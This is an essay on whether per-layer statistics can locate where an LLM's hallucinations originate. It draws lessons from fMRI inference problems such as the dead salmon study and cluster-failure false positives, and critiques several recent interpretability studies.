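# Can Layer Statistics Show Where a Neural Network's Failure Begins? Lessons from Brain Imaging

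## What it means to say a failure originates in a layer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token, a small piece of text, at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of processing steps called layers. Their best-known failure is hallucination, in which a model states something false as fluently as it states something true. Researchers in interpretability try to explain such failures by studying the activity inside the network. They often compute a statistic at every layer for both wrong and right answers, then look for the layer where the two differ most. It is easy to conclude that the failure begins at that layer.

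Since the early 1990s, neuroscientists have used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to compute a number for every small block of a living brain and colour in the blocks where the number is high. They have argued ever since about what conclusions these pictures support. Claims about layers need the same debate, because people use the phrase "the failure originates in layer 24" for at least five different findings.

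### How text moves through a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the original plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, but layers pass information to later layers through it. In large models it can be tens of thousands of numbers wide, and GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) has 96 layers.

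Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token to another, and the feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, works on each token separately. For the twelfth layer the arithmetic is:

*stream after layer 12 = stream after layer 11 + attention output of layer 12 + MLP output of layer 12*

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely the model is to write each token next.

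Attention weights determine which tokens an attention layer moves information from. The layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For the token it is updating, a head scores that token and every earlier one, then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. If a head updating the last word of a sentence gives "Australia" a weight of 0.7, then 70 percent of the mixture it brings over comes from that token. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate matrices determine what information the head takes from each token and how it writes that information to the token being updated. A statistic computed on attention weights alone therefore does not measure the content that moved.

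What a layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so layer 30 can read what layer 3 wrote as directly as it reads the output of layer 29. A measurement of the stream at layer 20 therefore includes what layers 1 to 19 contributed, and it may detect a fact that layer 20 did nothing to produce.

Researchers can measure each layer in several ways. They can compute statistics, such as the length of the vectors or how much the attention weights vary. They can use a probe, a small classifier trained on the layer's activations to predict a property, such as whether the statement is true. They can also apply the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into vocabulary scores as if the model stopped at that layer. Plotting any of these measurements against depth gives a layer profile. Researchers can also change the computation and observe the effect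 on the output. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, while ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value.

### How a brain map is made

fMRI records blood and infers neurons. Soares, Magalhães and colleagues (2016), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, set out the chain of events: neurons that work harder need more energy, the local vessels respond with a surge of oxygenated blood, and the scanner detects the changed balance between oxygenated and deoxygenated blood. The response is slow, peaking about five to six seconds after the stimulus. It also reflects mainly the input that groups of neurons receive and much less the signals they send out, according to the review *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*.

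The scanner returns a series of readings for each voxel, a box of brain tissue with sides measured in millimetres. A single reading means little, so researchers compare two conditions and call the difference a contrast. For example, the hearing study *Neural representation of three-dimensional acoustic space in the human temporal lobe* included trials with sounds from different directions and trials with silence. The researchers blurred the images slightly to reduce noise. At every voxel, they fitted a model of how the signal should rise and fall if that voxel responded to the sounds. They then contrasted sound trials with silent ones, kept the voxels that passed a statistical threshold corrected for the number of tests, and displayed them on a standard brain.

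Comparing sound with silence produced a map of active regions. Comparing left with right, up with down, and front with back produced no significant results in the same people with the same method. A brain map shows the result of one comparison, so a region that appears on it may not appear when the comparison changes.

Scientists still dispute what a coloured voxel implies about the neurons inside it. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people during arithmetic and an easy control task. Where the BOLD signal rose, it rose by about 0.37 percent. The team also estimated oxygen use, which changed in the opposite direction to the signal in about 40 percent of the voxels with a significant signal change. A reanalysis of their data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical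 uncertainty*, found that the oxygen estimates varied too much between people to establish the direction of change in 77.2 percent of voxels. In the rest, a rising signal mostly went with rising oxygen use, while falling signals were harder to interpret. The *eLife* assessment judged the reanalysis convincing, although one reviewer objected that a non-significant change may be a real absence of change. The 40 percent figure is therefore probably too high, but decreases in the signal remain hard to interpret.

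### Five findings under one phrase

A layer profile that compares wrong answers with right ones is also a contrast, and it is only one kind of evidence researchers may have when they name a layer. Suppose a model with 32 layers completes "Australia's capital city is" with "Sydney" but completes "Australia's parliament sits in" with "Canberra", so the right city is somewhere in the network. Five researchers look for the layer where the mistake originates, and none of them makes an error.

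| What "originates in layer L" means | What the researcher does | Layer found |
|---|---|---|
| A statistic peaks there | Compares the variance of attention weights between many wrong and many right answers | 24 |
| The wrong answer is first readable there | Applies the logit lens after every layer and notes where "Sydney" first ranks top | 19 |
| Restoring activity there corrects the output | Copies one layer's output at the final token from the "parliament" run into the "capital" run | 14 |
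| Removing the layer stops the failure | Deletes one layer's contribution at a time and reruns the model | 21 |
| The weights there are what should be changed | Edits one layer's weights at a time, then checks this answer and many unrelated ones | 6 |

A simple mechanism would produce all five results. At the token "Australia", the MLP in layer 6 writes information about the country into the stream, including the false claim that its capital is Sydney. Layers 5 and 7 write weaker versions of the same claim. In layer 14, an attention head retrieves the information needed to complete the sentence and brings it to the final token. A head in layer 16 retrieves a weaker copy. "Sydney" then rises in the ranking and at layer 19 overtakes "located", the generic continuation that had ranked first. Layer 21 widens the lead of whichever word ranks first. By layer 24 the answer is settled, and the heads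 there just happen to distribute their attention differently when the stream contains two competing cities.

Patching cannot find layer 6 because "Australia" opens both sentences. In this kind of model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the two runs are identical at "Australia" and copying activations between them changes nothing. Deleting layer 6 also fails, because the fainter versions from layers 5 and 7 still put Sydney ahead. Rewriting layer 6 works because a strong, correct entry outweighs the faint wrong ones. Deleting layer 14 leaves the copy from layer 16, which is enough to produce "Sydney" when nothing competes with it. Deleting layer 21 stops the false answer but does not repair the model, which then writes "Australia's capital city is located".

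He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) warn that finding which parts of a system respond more in one condition than in another establishes a correlation, not a causal role. For example, parts of the prefrontal cortex become active when people deceive, but researchers still debate whether those parts matter causally. They add that swapping in activity from another run can show that a component is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that it is necessary. Neuroscientists have studied brain damage to test necessity. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) explains that lesions show which regions a task requires, whereas activation shows which regions are engaged in it.

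Layer 21 in the example is necessary for "Sydney" but contains nothing about Australia. It would also be necessary for many correct answers. When every answer uses most of the network, a layer can easily be necessary for a wrong answer without being where the failure originates.

The five also differ in how much work they take. A statistic or a logit-lens reading needs only one pass through the model per answer, so researchers can collect thousands. With patching and ablation, they have to run the model again for each layer they test, and to judge an edit to the weights, they have to check what else it broke.

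### How far the comparison with the brain holds

Brain imaging and neural network research already share methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that linear probes are essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way of reading information from brain scans. Representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by which inputs they treat as alike, was first used on brain data and later applied to artificial networks.

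Brains and neural networks differ most in how much access researchers have to them. A researcher with a model's weights can record every activation directly, without the five-second delay of blood-flow measurements, so the dispute over oxygen has no counterpart here. Rerunning the model with the same weights and input also reproduces its activations, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, while neurons may fire differently in two identical experiments, as He and colleagues note. Chance enters mainly when the program picks the next token, and the researcher can switch it off. The researcher can also change any number in the middle of a run, an experiment that technical and ethical limits mostly rule out in people. People who can use a commercial model only through its public interface lack these advantages.

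A conclusion can be uncertain even when the network's activity is recorded exactly, because it still depends on which prompts and which model were chosen. The prompts are only a sample, and so is the model, since a second training run from a different random start might put the same skill elsewhere in the network.

Networks also differ from brains in that their layers run in sequence, so while the model processes one token, layer 24 cannot influence layer 14. Brain regions send signals back and forth, and the slow blood response blurs their timing further. "First" therefore has a clear meaning in a network that it seldom has in a brain scan, but only within a single token. Once the model has written a word, that word becomes part of the input, so whatever layer 24 did to the first word of an answer reaches layer 1 for the second. Layer profiles are also hard to interpret because each layer's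 vector contains the previous one plus an addition. Neighbouring layers therefore give similar readings, and a smooth hump in a profile may reflect slow accumulation rather than a special event at its peak.

The comparison is weakest in its units of analysis. Engineers chose the layers before training, and the trained network need not divide its functions along them. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, point out that the parts useful for explaining a network need not match the parts in its design. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. The best one depends on the aim, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language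 Models* (2026) offers some experimental support. It reports that researchers could isolate circuits for separate language functions by imitating the symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, and that these circuits overlapped heavily.

Brains, too, have regions that take part in many functions. But He and colleagues suspect that networks may be harder to map. If biological learning acts more locally than the training of artificial networks, it may produce more modular brains. This conjecture runs against the common hope that a fully visible system must be easier to map.

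### What neuroscience-minded researchers recommend

Vilas and colleagues argue that many studies in both interpretability and cognitive neuroscience treat a mechanism as explained once they have located a component with a causal effect on the behaviour, and leave open what the component does. They call for explanations at four levels, using factual recall as an example. The top level defines the problem, which is to supply the missing third term given a subject and a relation (France, capital). The second level describes an algorithm for solving it, for instance one that raises the scores of everything associated with the subject, does the same for the relation, combines the scores and picks the highest. The third level describes the basic operations the algorithm needs, such as a memory lookup that detects a pattern and returns the information paired with it. Only the bottom level specifies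 which parts of the network carry out these operations, and a layer number belongs there.

Their advice on testing is easier to apply right away. Researchers should ask how likely their method would be to show that the proposed mechanism is absent if it were absent. The mechanism's predictions should at least differ from those expected of an untrained model. A claim meant to be general should hold across subject areas, random initializations and model sizes, and with prompts as users actually write them.

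He et al. also build on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. For example, a cash register adds numbers, its procedure may use decimal or binary, and its parts may be gears or chips. They think interpretability research has concentrated on the parts and should start with the behaviour. For hallucination, that would mean finding out which kinds users meet most often before looking for a circuit, since two kinds of false answer may have nothing in common inside the model. He et al. concede that some neuroscientists prefer to start with the hardware and work upwards, because everyday words such as "memory" may not correspond to anything in it.

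Both papers argue from experience in another field, and neither presents experimental evidence that its programme leads to better explanations of networks. Others have since drawn on the same history. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers treat every interpretability claim as a statistical and causal inference. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose treating even the choice of unit as a hypothesis.

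In 1999, the philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned the value of locating mental functions at all. He wrote that if the mind is anywhere, it is north of the neck, and asked, "What exactly turns on knowing how far north?" Chatham and Badre (2014), in *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*, reply that location becomes informative when a theory makes a prediction about it. For example, evidence that imagery needs the primary visual cortex, which lays out visual features like a picture, would count against the theory that mental images are purely symbolic.

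Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One researcher thinks the model has stored a false fact, and another thinks it misreads the question. If the stored fact is false, a probe should be able to read Sydney as the capital at the token "Australia" by layer 7, before the word "capital" has appeared in the sentence. If the model misreads the question, the stored fact should be correct at that token, and the error should appear only at later tokens.

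## How layer statistics have been read as the origin of hallucination

Several research groups have used layer profiles to locate the origin of hallucination, and they have arrived at different layers. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2025) claim in *SYMLoc* that hallucinations originate in layers 2 to 4, very close to the input.

Lamba and colleagues suspect that certain kinds of words, which they call symbolic, lead models to make errors. They sort these words into five categories: modifiers, named entities, numbers, negation, and words that signal an exception, such as "except" or "but". Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, wrongly agreed that people use only 10 percent of their brains.

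They tested five models with downloadable weights: Google's Gemma 2 in three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 1,000 questions from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with made-up ones, and 817 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The models hallucinated on 70 to 91 percent of the HaluEval questions and 86 to 100 percent of the TruthfulQA questions, depending on the model and the category.

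### From attention weights to a peak

To find out where this happens, Lamba and colleagues measured how much attention the symbolic words receive. For one prompt, one layer and one category of words, they calculate:

*a = (1 / (H × T × n)) × Σ A[h, i, j]*

Here H is the number of attention heads in the layer, T is the number of tokens in the prompt, and n is the number of those tokens in the category. A[h, i, j] is the weight that head h gives to token j when updating token i. The sum runs over all heads, all tokens i, and only the tokens j in the category. If the layer has one head and a ten-token prompt has one token in the category, "not", then *a* is the sum of the ten weights on "not", divided by ten.

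Every prompt gives one such value per layer. The researchers then take the standard deviation of all N values at that layer, where μ is their mean:

*SD = √( (1/N) × Σ (aₖ − μ)² )*

They ran everything four times, but rerunning the same model on the same prompt adds almost no information.

The standard deviation was highest in layers 2 to 4. It was about 0.17 at layer 2 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.15 in Gemma-2-9B, and 0.16 to 0.17 in the two Llama models. The paper includes no profile for the 27-billion-parameter model. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2-2B, the standard deviation settled at 0.05 to 0.08. The spikes were most pronounced for negation and exceptions.

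Lamba and colleagues interpret the peak as instability. Layers 2 to 4 are among the first to put words in context, so if the model handles "not" erratically there, the error passes through the residual stream and later layers build a confident false answer on it. The profiles of different models also correlate above 0.8, which they take as a sign that the problem is built into transformers.

### What the design leaves out

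A high standard deviation means that "not" receives more attention in some prompts than in others. Each prompt has one value of *a* at each layer, and the model may have handled every prompt consistently, just as heights can vary a lot in a primary school without any child's height being unstable. The standard deviation describes variation across the prompts, so it cannot show what went wrong in a single answer.

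Lamba and colleagues also pool the attention values from all prompts without comparing right answers with wrong ones. If attention to "not" varied just as much among the questions the model answered correctly, the early peak would be unrelated to hallucination. For some categories this comparison is impossible, because the two smaller Gemma models gave wrong answers to every TruthfulQA question that contains a number. The study also gives a hallucination rate for questions that contain a modifier but none for questions without one. Because it counts verbs as modifiers, nearly every question contains one.

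*HALMES* (2026) makes the missing comparison between correct and hallucinated answers, in models that answer questions about images. Attention to the image was higher in the early layers when the models answered correctly, and higher in the middle and deep layers when they hallucinated. This pattern correlates with hallucination, but the correlation doesn't show that it causes hallucination.

Two rough checks using the published figures in *SYMLoc* give the claim little support. If early variance causes hallucination, models with a higher variance peak should hallucinate more. Gemma-2-9B has a lower peak than Llama-2-7B, yet it hallucinates more in all five categories on both benchmarks. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against the claim. Models should also hallucinate more on categories with a higher peak, but on HaluEval all four plotted models hallucinate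 least on questions with negation. Results on TruthfulQA are mixed. The Llama models hallucinate most on negation, while the two smaller Gemma models hallucinate least on it.

Lamba and colleagues do not intervene in the network either. They do not test whether changing the attention in layers 2 to 4 improves the answers, and they leave prompt-level interventions to future work. The idea that early instability spreads and corrupts later layers is therefore untested.

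The researchers' own profiles also contain peaks that they explain differently. In Llama-3.1-8B the standard deviation rises again between layers 10 and 17, and in Llama-2-7B it rises again after layer 24. They also report a surge at layer 32 in all models, which they attribute to "output dynamics rather than causal instability". That may be right, but they treat the same statistic as a cause at layer 2 and a side effect at layer 32 without giving a test that would tell the two apart. Gemma-2-2B also has only 26 layers, so it cannot have a surge at layer 32. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42, ten more layers follow layer 32, so a surge there can hardly be a feature of the output.

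### Prompt length as a rival explanation

Variance in *a* can arise without any failure in the model. What follows is reasoning about the formula, not an experimental finding.

A model that attends uniformly would, when updating each token, divide its attention equally among that token and all the earlier ones, regardless of their meaning. In a ten-token prompt, the second token would receive nothing from the first, which comes before it. It would receive 1/2 from itself, 1/3 from the third token, and so on down to 1/10 from the last. These add up to 1.93, for an average of 0.193 across the ten tokens. In a 40-token prompt, the average would be 0.082. If half the prompts had 10 tokens and half had 40, the standard deviation of this average across prompts would be about 0.055.

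Position matters too. The ninth token receives more in the long prompt (0.039) than in the short one (0.021). The questions in the study range from fewer than 10 tokens to more than 50, and words like "not" can appear almost anywhere in them, so some of the variance must come from length and position alone.

The same arithmetic applies to a second piece of evidence. Lamba and colleagues took one example question for each category and compared the symbolic word with the token that received the most attention. In "Which of these countries is not a member of the Arctic Council?", layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B gave "not" 0.045 and "which" 0.115. They conclude that the model neglects the word that matters most for the logic. But "which" comes first, so every later token can attend to it. If the question is the whole prompt and has 13 tokens, a model that spreads each token's attention evenly over itself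 and the tokens before it would give "which" about 3.5 times as much attention as "not", compared with about 2.6 times in Gemma-2-2B. Putting an instruction before the question would narrow the gap in the uniform model, but "which" would still receive more attention than "not".

Uniform attention by itself produces the same variance at every layer, so it could explain a peak only if average attention also changed with depth. There is some evidence that it does. Lamba and colleagues report average attention at two layers per model, and for open questions it was lower at the deeper layer in all 25 combinations of model and category. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, attention to negation fell from 0.0183 at layer 15 to 0.0031 at layer 28.

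A standard deviation can fall because the mean falls. Suppose a deeper layer gives the second token only a quarter of its former attention and sends the rest to the first token. The second token's average attention drops to 0.048 in the short prompts and 0.020 in the long ones, and the standard deviation drops from 0.055 to 0.014. On a plot, the layer would look four times as stable, although the ratio between the two averages hasn't changed.

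The table starts at layer 10, so it doesn't show whether this accounts for the peak at layers 2 to 4. The evidence from the single example question is mixed. In Gemma-2-2B, "not" received far more attention at layer 3 (0.045) than negation received on average at layer 10 (0.017), as the rival explanation requires. In Llama-3.1-8B, it received less at layer 3 (0.006) than the average at layer 15 (0.018). Anyone with the data could settle the matter by dividing the standard deviation by the mean at each layer and comparing only prompts of equal length with the negation word in the same position. Looking at the extreme cases would also help, because in the deeper layers of Gemma-2-2B the standard deviation is several times the tabulated average, which suggests that a few prompts with very high values produce most of the spread.

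### Studies that name other layers

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, describe hallucination as a gradual drift that ends much later in the network. They study cases where a familiar association competes with the meaning the context calls for. In one example, the prompt places the model at a concert where it sees a bass, and the model answers yes when asked whether the bass is a fish.

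Their method combines several interpretability tools, including patching, to draw a network of concepts at each layer, with a weight on every link. They then compute a score:

*DSS = strength of the correct pathways / strength of all active pathways*

A score near 1 means that the meaning required by the context dominates. In one example from the model Qwen 3, the right meaning related to a river and the wrong one to money. The money meaning began to compete at layer 15, which the researchers call the onset, and later overtook the river meaning. By layer 28, the "commitment layer", the correct pathway had collapsed, and the researchers describe the error as inevitable from that point.

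The evidence doesn't support the word "inevitable". A score that collapses at layer 28 and stays low shows what happened in that run. To show that the error had become inevitable, the researchers would have to push the model towards the river meaning after layer 28 and find that it made no difference. They suggest intervening at the commitment layer, which would make little sense if nothing could change the outcome there. They also acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the two pathways.

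Their strongest statistic is a correlation of −0.863 between average DSS and hallucination rate across models. But they calculated this DSS from the final layer, so the correlation cannot support layer 15 or layer 28 as the origin of hallucination. The correlation is also less surprising than it looks. The strength of the competing pathways at the final layer largely determines which answer the model gives, so a low score there is close to a restatement of the wrong answer.

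*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) also points to the deeper layers. The researchers had Llama-2-7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages, including questions the passages could not answer. A second model labelled each answer as supported or unsupported by its passage, and the researchers trained classifiers to predict these labels from Llama's internal activations. One classifier processed each layer separately and added up the results. Its weights suggested that deeper layers separate supported from unsupported answers better than early layers do. The paper gives no figures for individual layers.

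Even with such figures, stronger signals in deeper layers would not show that hallucination begins there. Similarly, if a probe decodes "Sydney" at layer 20, the error may still have come from layer 6. The weights of a combined classifier are also hard to interpret, because the classifier can divide weight among similar neighbouring layers in many ways.

Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, also identified layers 22 and 23, but by a different method. In a demonstration on a single prompt, they asked a model for the capital of Epsilon, a city they had made up, and it gave a fabricated answer. When they removed a small part of the activations at layer 22 or 23, the model mostly responded that it did not know. They found the removal less effective at shallow layers, though at layer 2 it also produced this response in two of four settings.

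### Do the studies disagree?

Lamba and colleagues and Salehmohamed and colleagues both studied Llama-2-7B, so a difference between models cannot explain why one group points to layers 2 to 4 and the other to the deeper layers. But one group measured how unevenly the words of a question receive attention across prompts, while the other measured how well a classifier can tell from the activations whether an answer has support. Both measurements could be correct, because they contradict each other only if each marks the place where hallucination begins.

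*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the choice of statistic matters, because it applies two statistics to the same model and the same answers. Aiersilan scored both by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On HaluEval, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B did best at layer 15 of 32, with an AUROC of 0.998. Attention entropy, which measures how widely a token spreads its attention, did best at the first layer, with 0.941. Aiersilan measured entropy at only three layers, so its true peak may be at another layer, but it clearly worked better at the first layer than in the middle.

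The early entropy signal plausibly comes from the evidence passages in this experiment's HaluEval prompts, since the model focused its attention when the passage supported the answer. On TruthfulQA, which has no such passages, entropy did best at the last layer instead of near the start of the network, and even there it barely beat guessing (0.603).

The peaks of probe profiles move less, but they are broad. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found the best layer at 14 in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen. On one benchmark, Qwen's layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93. When scores are this close, a difference in the third decimal may determine which layer ranks first. In Aiersilan's simplest test, which used statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", the probe's best layer in Llama-3.1-8B moved to 32 because many layers were nearly perfect and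 the choice between them was arbitrary.

| Study | Statistic | Whose answers | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamba and colleagues | Variation across prompts in attention to symbolic words | None, only the questions | 2–4 |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Strength of the correct meaning against its rivals | The model's own, one example | 15 to 28 |
| Salehmohamed and colleagues | Weights in a classifier that combines all layers | The model's own | Deeper layers |
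| Aiersilan | Linear probe; attention entropy | Supplied by the benchmark | 15; first (Llama, HaluEval) |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear probe | Supplied by the benchmark | 14, 16 or 18, depending on the model |
| HARP, by Hu and colleagues | Output after removing part of the activations | The model's own, one prompt | 22–23 |

The studies also differ in whose answers they examine, which may matter more than the statistic. Aiersilan recorded a model's activations as it read ready-made true and false answers, as did Lee and colleagues. Recognising a false sentence and producing one may involve different processes. Lee and colleagues checked this in a small pilot with 817 examples. They found a direction in Qwen's activations that distinguishes true from false answers, and a probe scored 0.943 on answers supplied by the benchmark. When they applied the direction to answers Qwen wrote itself,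 the score fell to 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. A profile of supplied answers therefore may not show where the model's own hallucinations arise.

"Where" can also mean a position in the text. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examine the token where the model commits to an answer. They add up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin a correct answer, and call the total substantial if it is at least 0.2. Across nine models with up to 72 billion parameters, the total was substantial in 16 to 47 percent of hallucinations, and this share rose with model size.

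In one example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model split a probability of about 0.50 among several ways of starting the name, including "Saint" (0.244) and "St" (0.115). The wrong answer started with "Mos", which had a probability of 0.312. The error came from choosing the single most likely token, even though the correct answer had a higher total probability. This can happen without any layer losing the right answer.

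Such clear cases are a minority, though. In about 80 percent of the failures that Yeom and colleagues count, the first token fitted the correct answer but the rest did not, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Some of the probability on "Adam" may have been for "Adam Levine" from the start. Cases where the model chose a wrong first token despite substantial probability on the right answer made up 3 to 10 percent of all hallucinations.

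### What layer profiles are good for

A detector can be useful without identifying where a hallucination originates. Detection from layer profiles adds little time because the model computes the activations anyway. In tests by Salehmohamed and colleagues, the classifiers took at most 7 milliseconds per answer, while writing the answer took more than 4 seconds. Their best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.858 on 5,000 answers that were not in its training data. The model had written these answers itself, so the result is more relevant to everyday use than a higher score on answers supplied to it.

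Detecting doubtful answers hardly depends on finding the exact peak layer, because a probe on the middle layer works almost as well. Lee and colleagues reached 0.952 with the best layer for each model and dataset, 0.941 by always using the middle layer, and 0.954 by averaging the predictions of the best five layers, which they chose on training data alone.

It matters more whether the detector works on new material. Lee and colleagues found almost unrelated directions on different benchmarks, so a probe trained on one kind of question may need new examples before it works on another. But Hu and colleagues' HARP detector, trained on the model's own answers to trivia questions, did almost as well on a second set of open questions as a detector trained on that set. The two groups used different methods and benchmarks, so it is hard to say why HARP's results carried over so much better.

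Layer profiles can also help researchers choose where to try skipping a layer or steering its activations, since a large model has too many components to test every combination. Lee and colleagues experimented at layer 18 of Qwen, one of their best detection layers. When they removed the direction associated with false answers, the model chose true answers more often on a multiple-choice test, and when they strengthened it, the model chose them less often. This suggests that the direction affects the model's choices, but the same change might work just as well at layer 12, so the result doesn't show that layer 18 is special.

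The early peak in *SYMLoc* could lead to an experiment of this kind. If uneven attention to "not" in layers 2 to 4 causes hallucinations, holding that attention steady should improve the model's answers to questions with negation. Doing so should help more than the same change in layers 12 to 14, and it should help less on questions where the model already handled the negation correctly but got a fact wrong.

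## False positives from noise and untrained networks

Every layer profile has a highest point, even if its values are 32 random numbers. It therefore makes sense to check whether noise alone could have produced a peak before interpreting it. Neuroscientists learned how easily noise produces convincing brain maps when they scanned a dead fish, and later when they ran millions of analyses on scans of people at rest.

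### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner (*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*). They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. Each block of four photographs lasted ten seconds and was followed by 12 seconds of rest. The task took just under six minutes.

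They analysed the scan much as they would have analysed a person's. At every voxel they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. They kept voxels that had a p-value below 0.001 and formed clusters of at least three. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the photographs had no effect.) A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column met these criteria.

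A typical fMRI image contains about 130,000 voxels. At a significance threshold of 0.001, about 130 of them will pass even if none responds to anything. Limiting the analysis to the 60,000 or so voxels of a human brain still leaves about 60 false positives. Requiring the voxels to form a group removes some of these, but nobody knows in advance how many. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which random noise almost always produced "activity" at a threshold of 0.005 with a minimum group size of ten voxels.

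Two common corrections limit false positives across many tests. One controls the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive anywhere in the map. Its simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The other controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. Bennett and colleagues tried both, using a less strict method than Bonferroni to control the family-wise error rate. Neither correction left any active voxels in the salmon, either at the usual level of 0.05 or at 0.25.

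The corrected statistics therefore worked. The salmon study was a warning to the many researchers who left the correction out. In 2008, about a quarter of the relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* reported no correction, and at one conference poster session 33 of 42 researchers had not used one.

A scan of one dead fish can show that an uncorrected analysis finds activity where there is none, but not how often this happens or whether the corrections work in living brains, where the noise is more complicated.

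### Resting brains as a test of the software

Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson measured the error rate in *Cluster failure* (2016), using public scans of 499 healthy people resting without a task. An earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), explains the procedure. The researchers ran the usual analysis as if the people had performed a task, for example ten seconds of activity followed by ten seconds of rest. In one version they drew 20 people at random, split them into two groups of ten and tested whether the groups differed. Because the groups were random, any significant difference was a false positive.

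They repeated this a thousand times for each combination of settings in the three most common software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, for a total of about 3 million analyses. With a family-wise error rate of 5 percent, about 50 of every thousand analyses should have produced at least one false positive.

The false positive rate stayed at or below 5 percent when the software tested each voxel separately, but it reached 60 percent in the earlier version of the study when the software tested clusters.

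A cluster test first applies an entry threshold to every voxel and joins neighbouring voxels that pass into clusters. It then checks whether each cluster is larger than noise would produce. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains the rationale, which is that two neighbouring voxels are less likely than one to pass a threshold by chance. How much less likely depends on how closely neighbouring voxels resemble each other in pure noise. When they are very similar, meaning the noise is smooth, large clusters are common.

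SPM and FSL calculated the expected cluster size from a theory that made two assumptions about smoothness. The first was that the similarity between voxels falls with distance along a particular bell-shaped curve. To test this, Eklund and colleagues shifted maps of pure noise by 1 to 20 millimetres and correlated each with the original. The real curve had a much longer tail, so distant voxels resembled each other more than the theory predicted. The second assumption was that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain, but its smoothness varies. False clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a region towards the back of the brain, and least often in white matter.

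Error rates were much lower with a strict entry threshold of 0.001 than with a lenient one of 0.01, though still almost always above 5 percent. The long tail probably explains the difference. The lenient threshold leaves large clusters, and their size depends on the tail. Clusters are smaller under the strict threshold, so their size depends mainly on close neighbours, where the curve fits well.

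Eklund and colleagues also tested a popular rule of thumb that accepts any cluster of at least 80 cubic millimetres after an entry threshold of 0.001. The rule produced false positives in 50 to 90 percent of analyses with every tool except one. The salmon's cluster was 81 cubic millimetres, just above the rule's minimum.

They also tried a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see what chance produces and doesn't require a theory of smoothness. Its error rate stayed close to 5 percent in comparisons between two groups.

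### The dispute over the findings

*Cluster failure* originally implied that its results cast doubt on 40,000 studies, roughly the whole fMRI literature. Nichols soon regretted the number and offered a rough estimate in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). About 80 percent of the papers contained original data. Of those, 59 percent corrected for multiple tests, 79 percent of the corrected studies used cluster tests, and 24 percent of the cluster studies used an entry threshold of 0.01 or a more lenient one:

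*40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600*

The journal first declined to print an erratum because the change concerned interpretation, not fact, but it later agreed. By the same arithmetic, about 13,000 papers had used no correction for multiple comparisons. This problem, which the salmon study demonstrated, was several times more common than the worst problem in *Cluster failure*. Nichols did not conclude that all these papers were wrong. Strong effects would survive a better analysis, but barely significant results might not.

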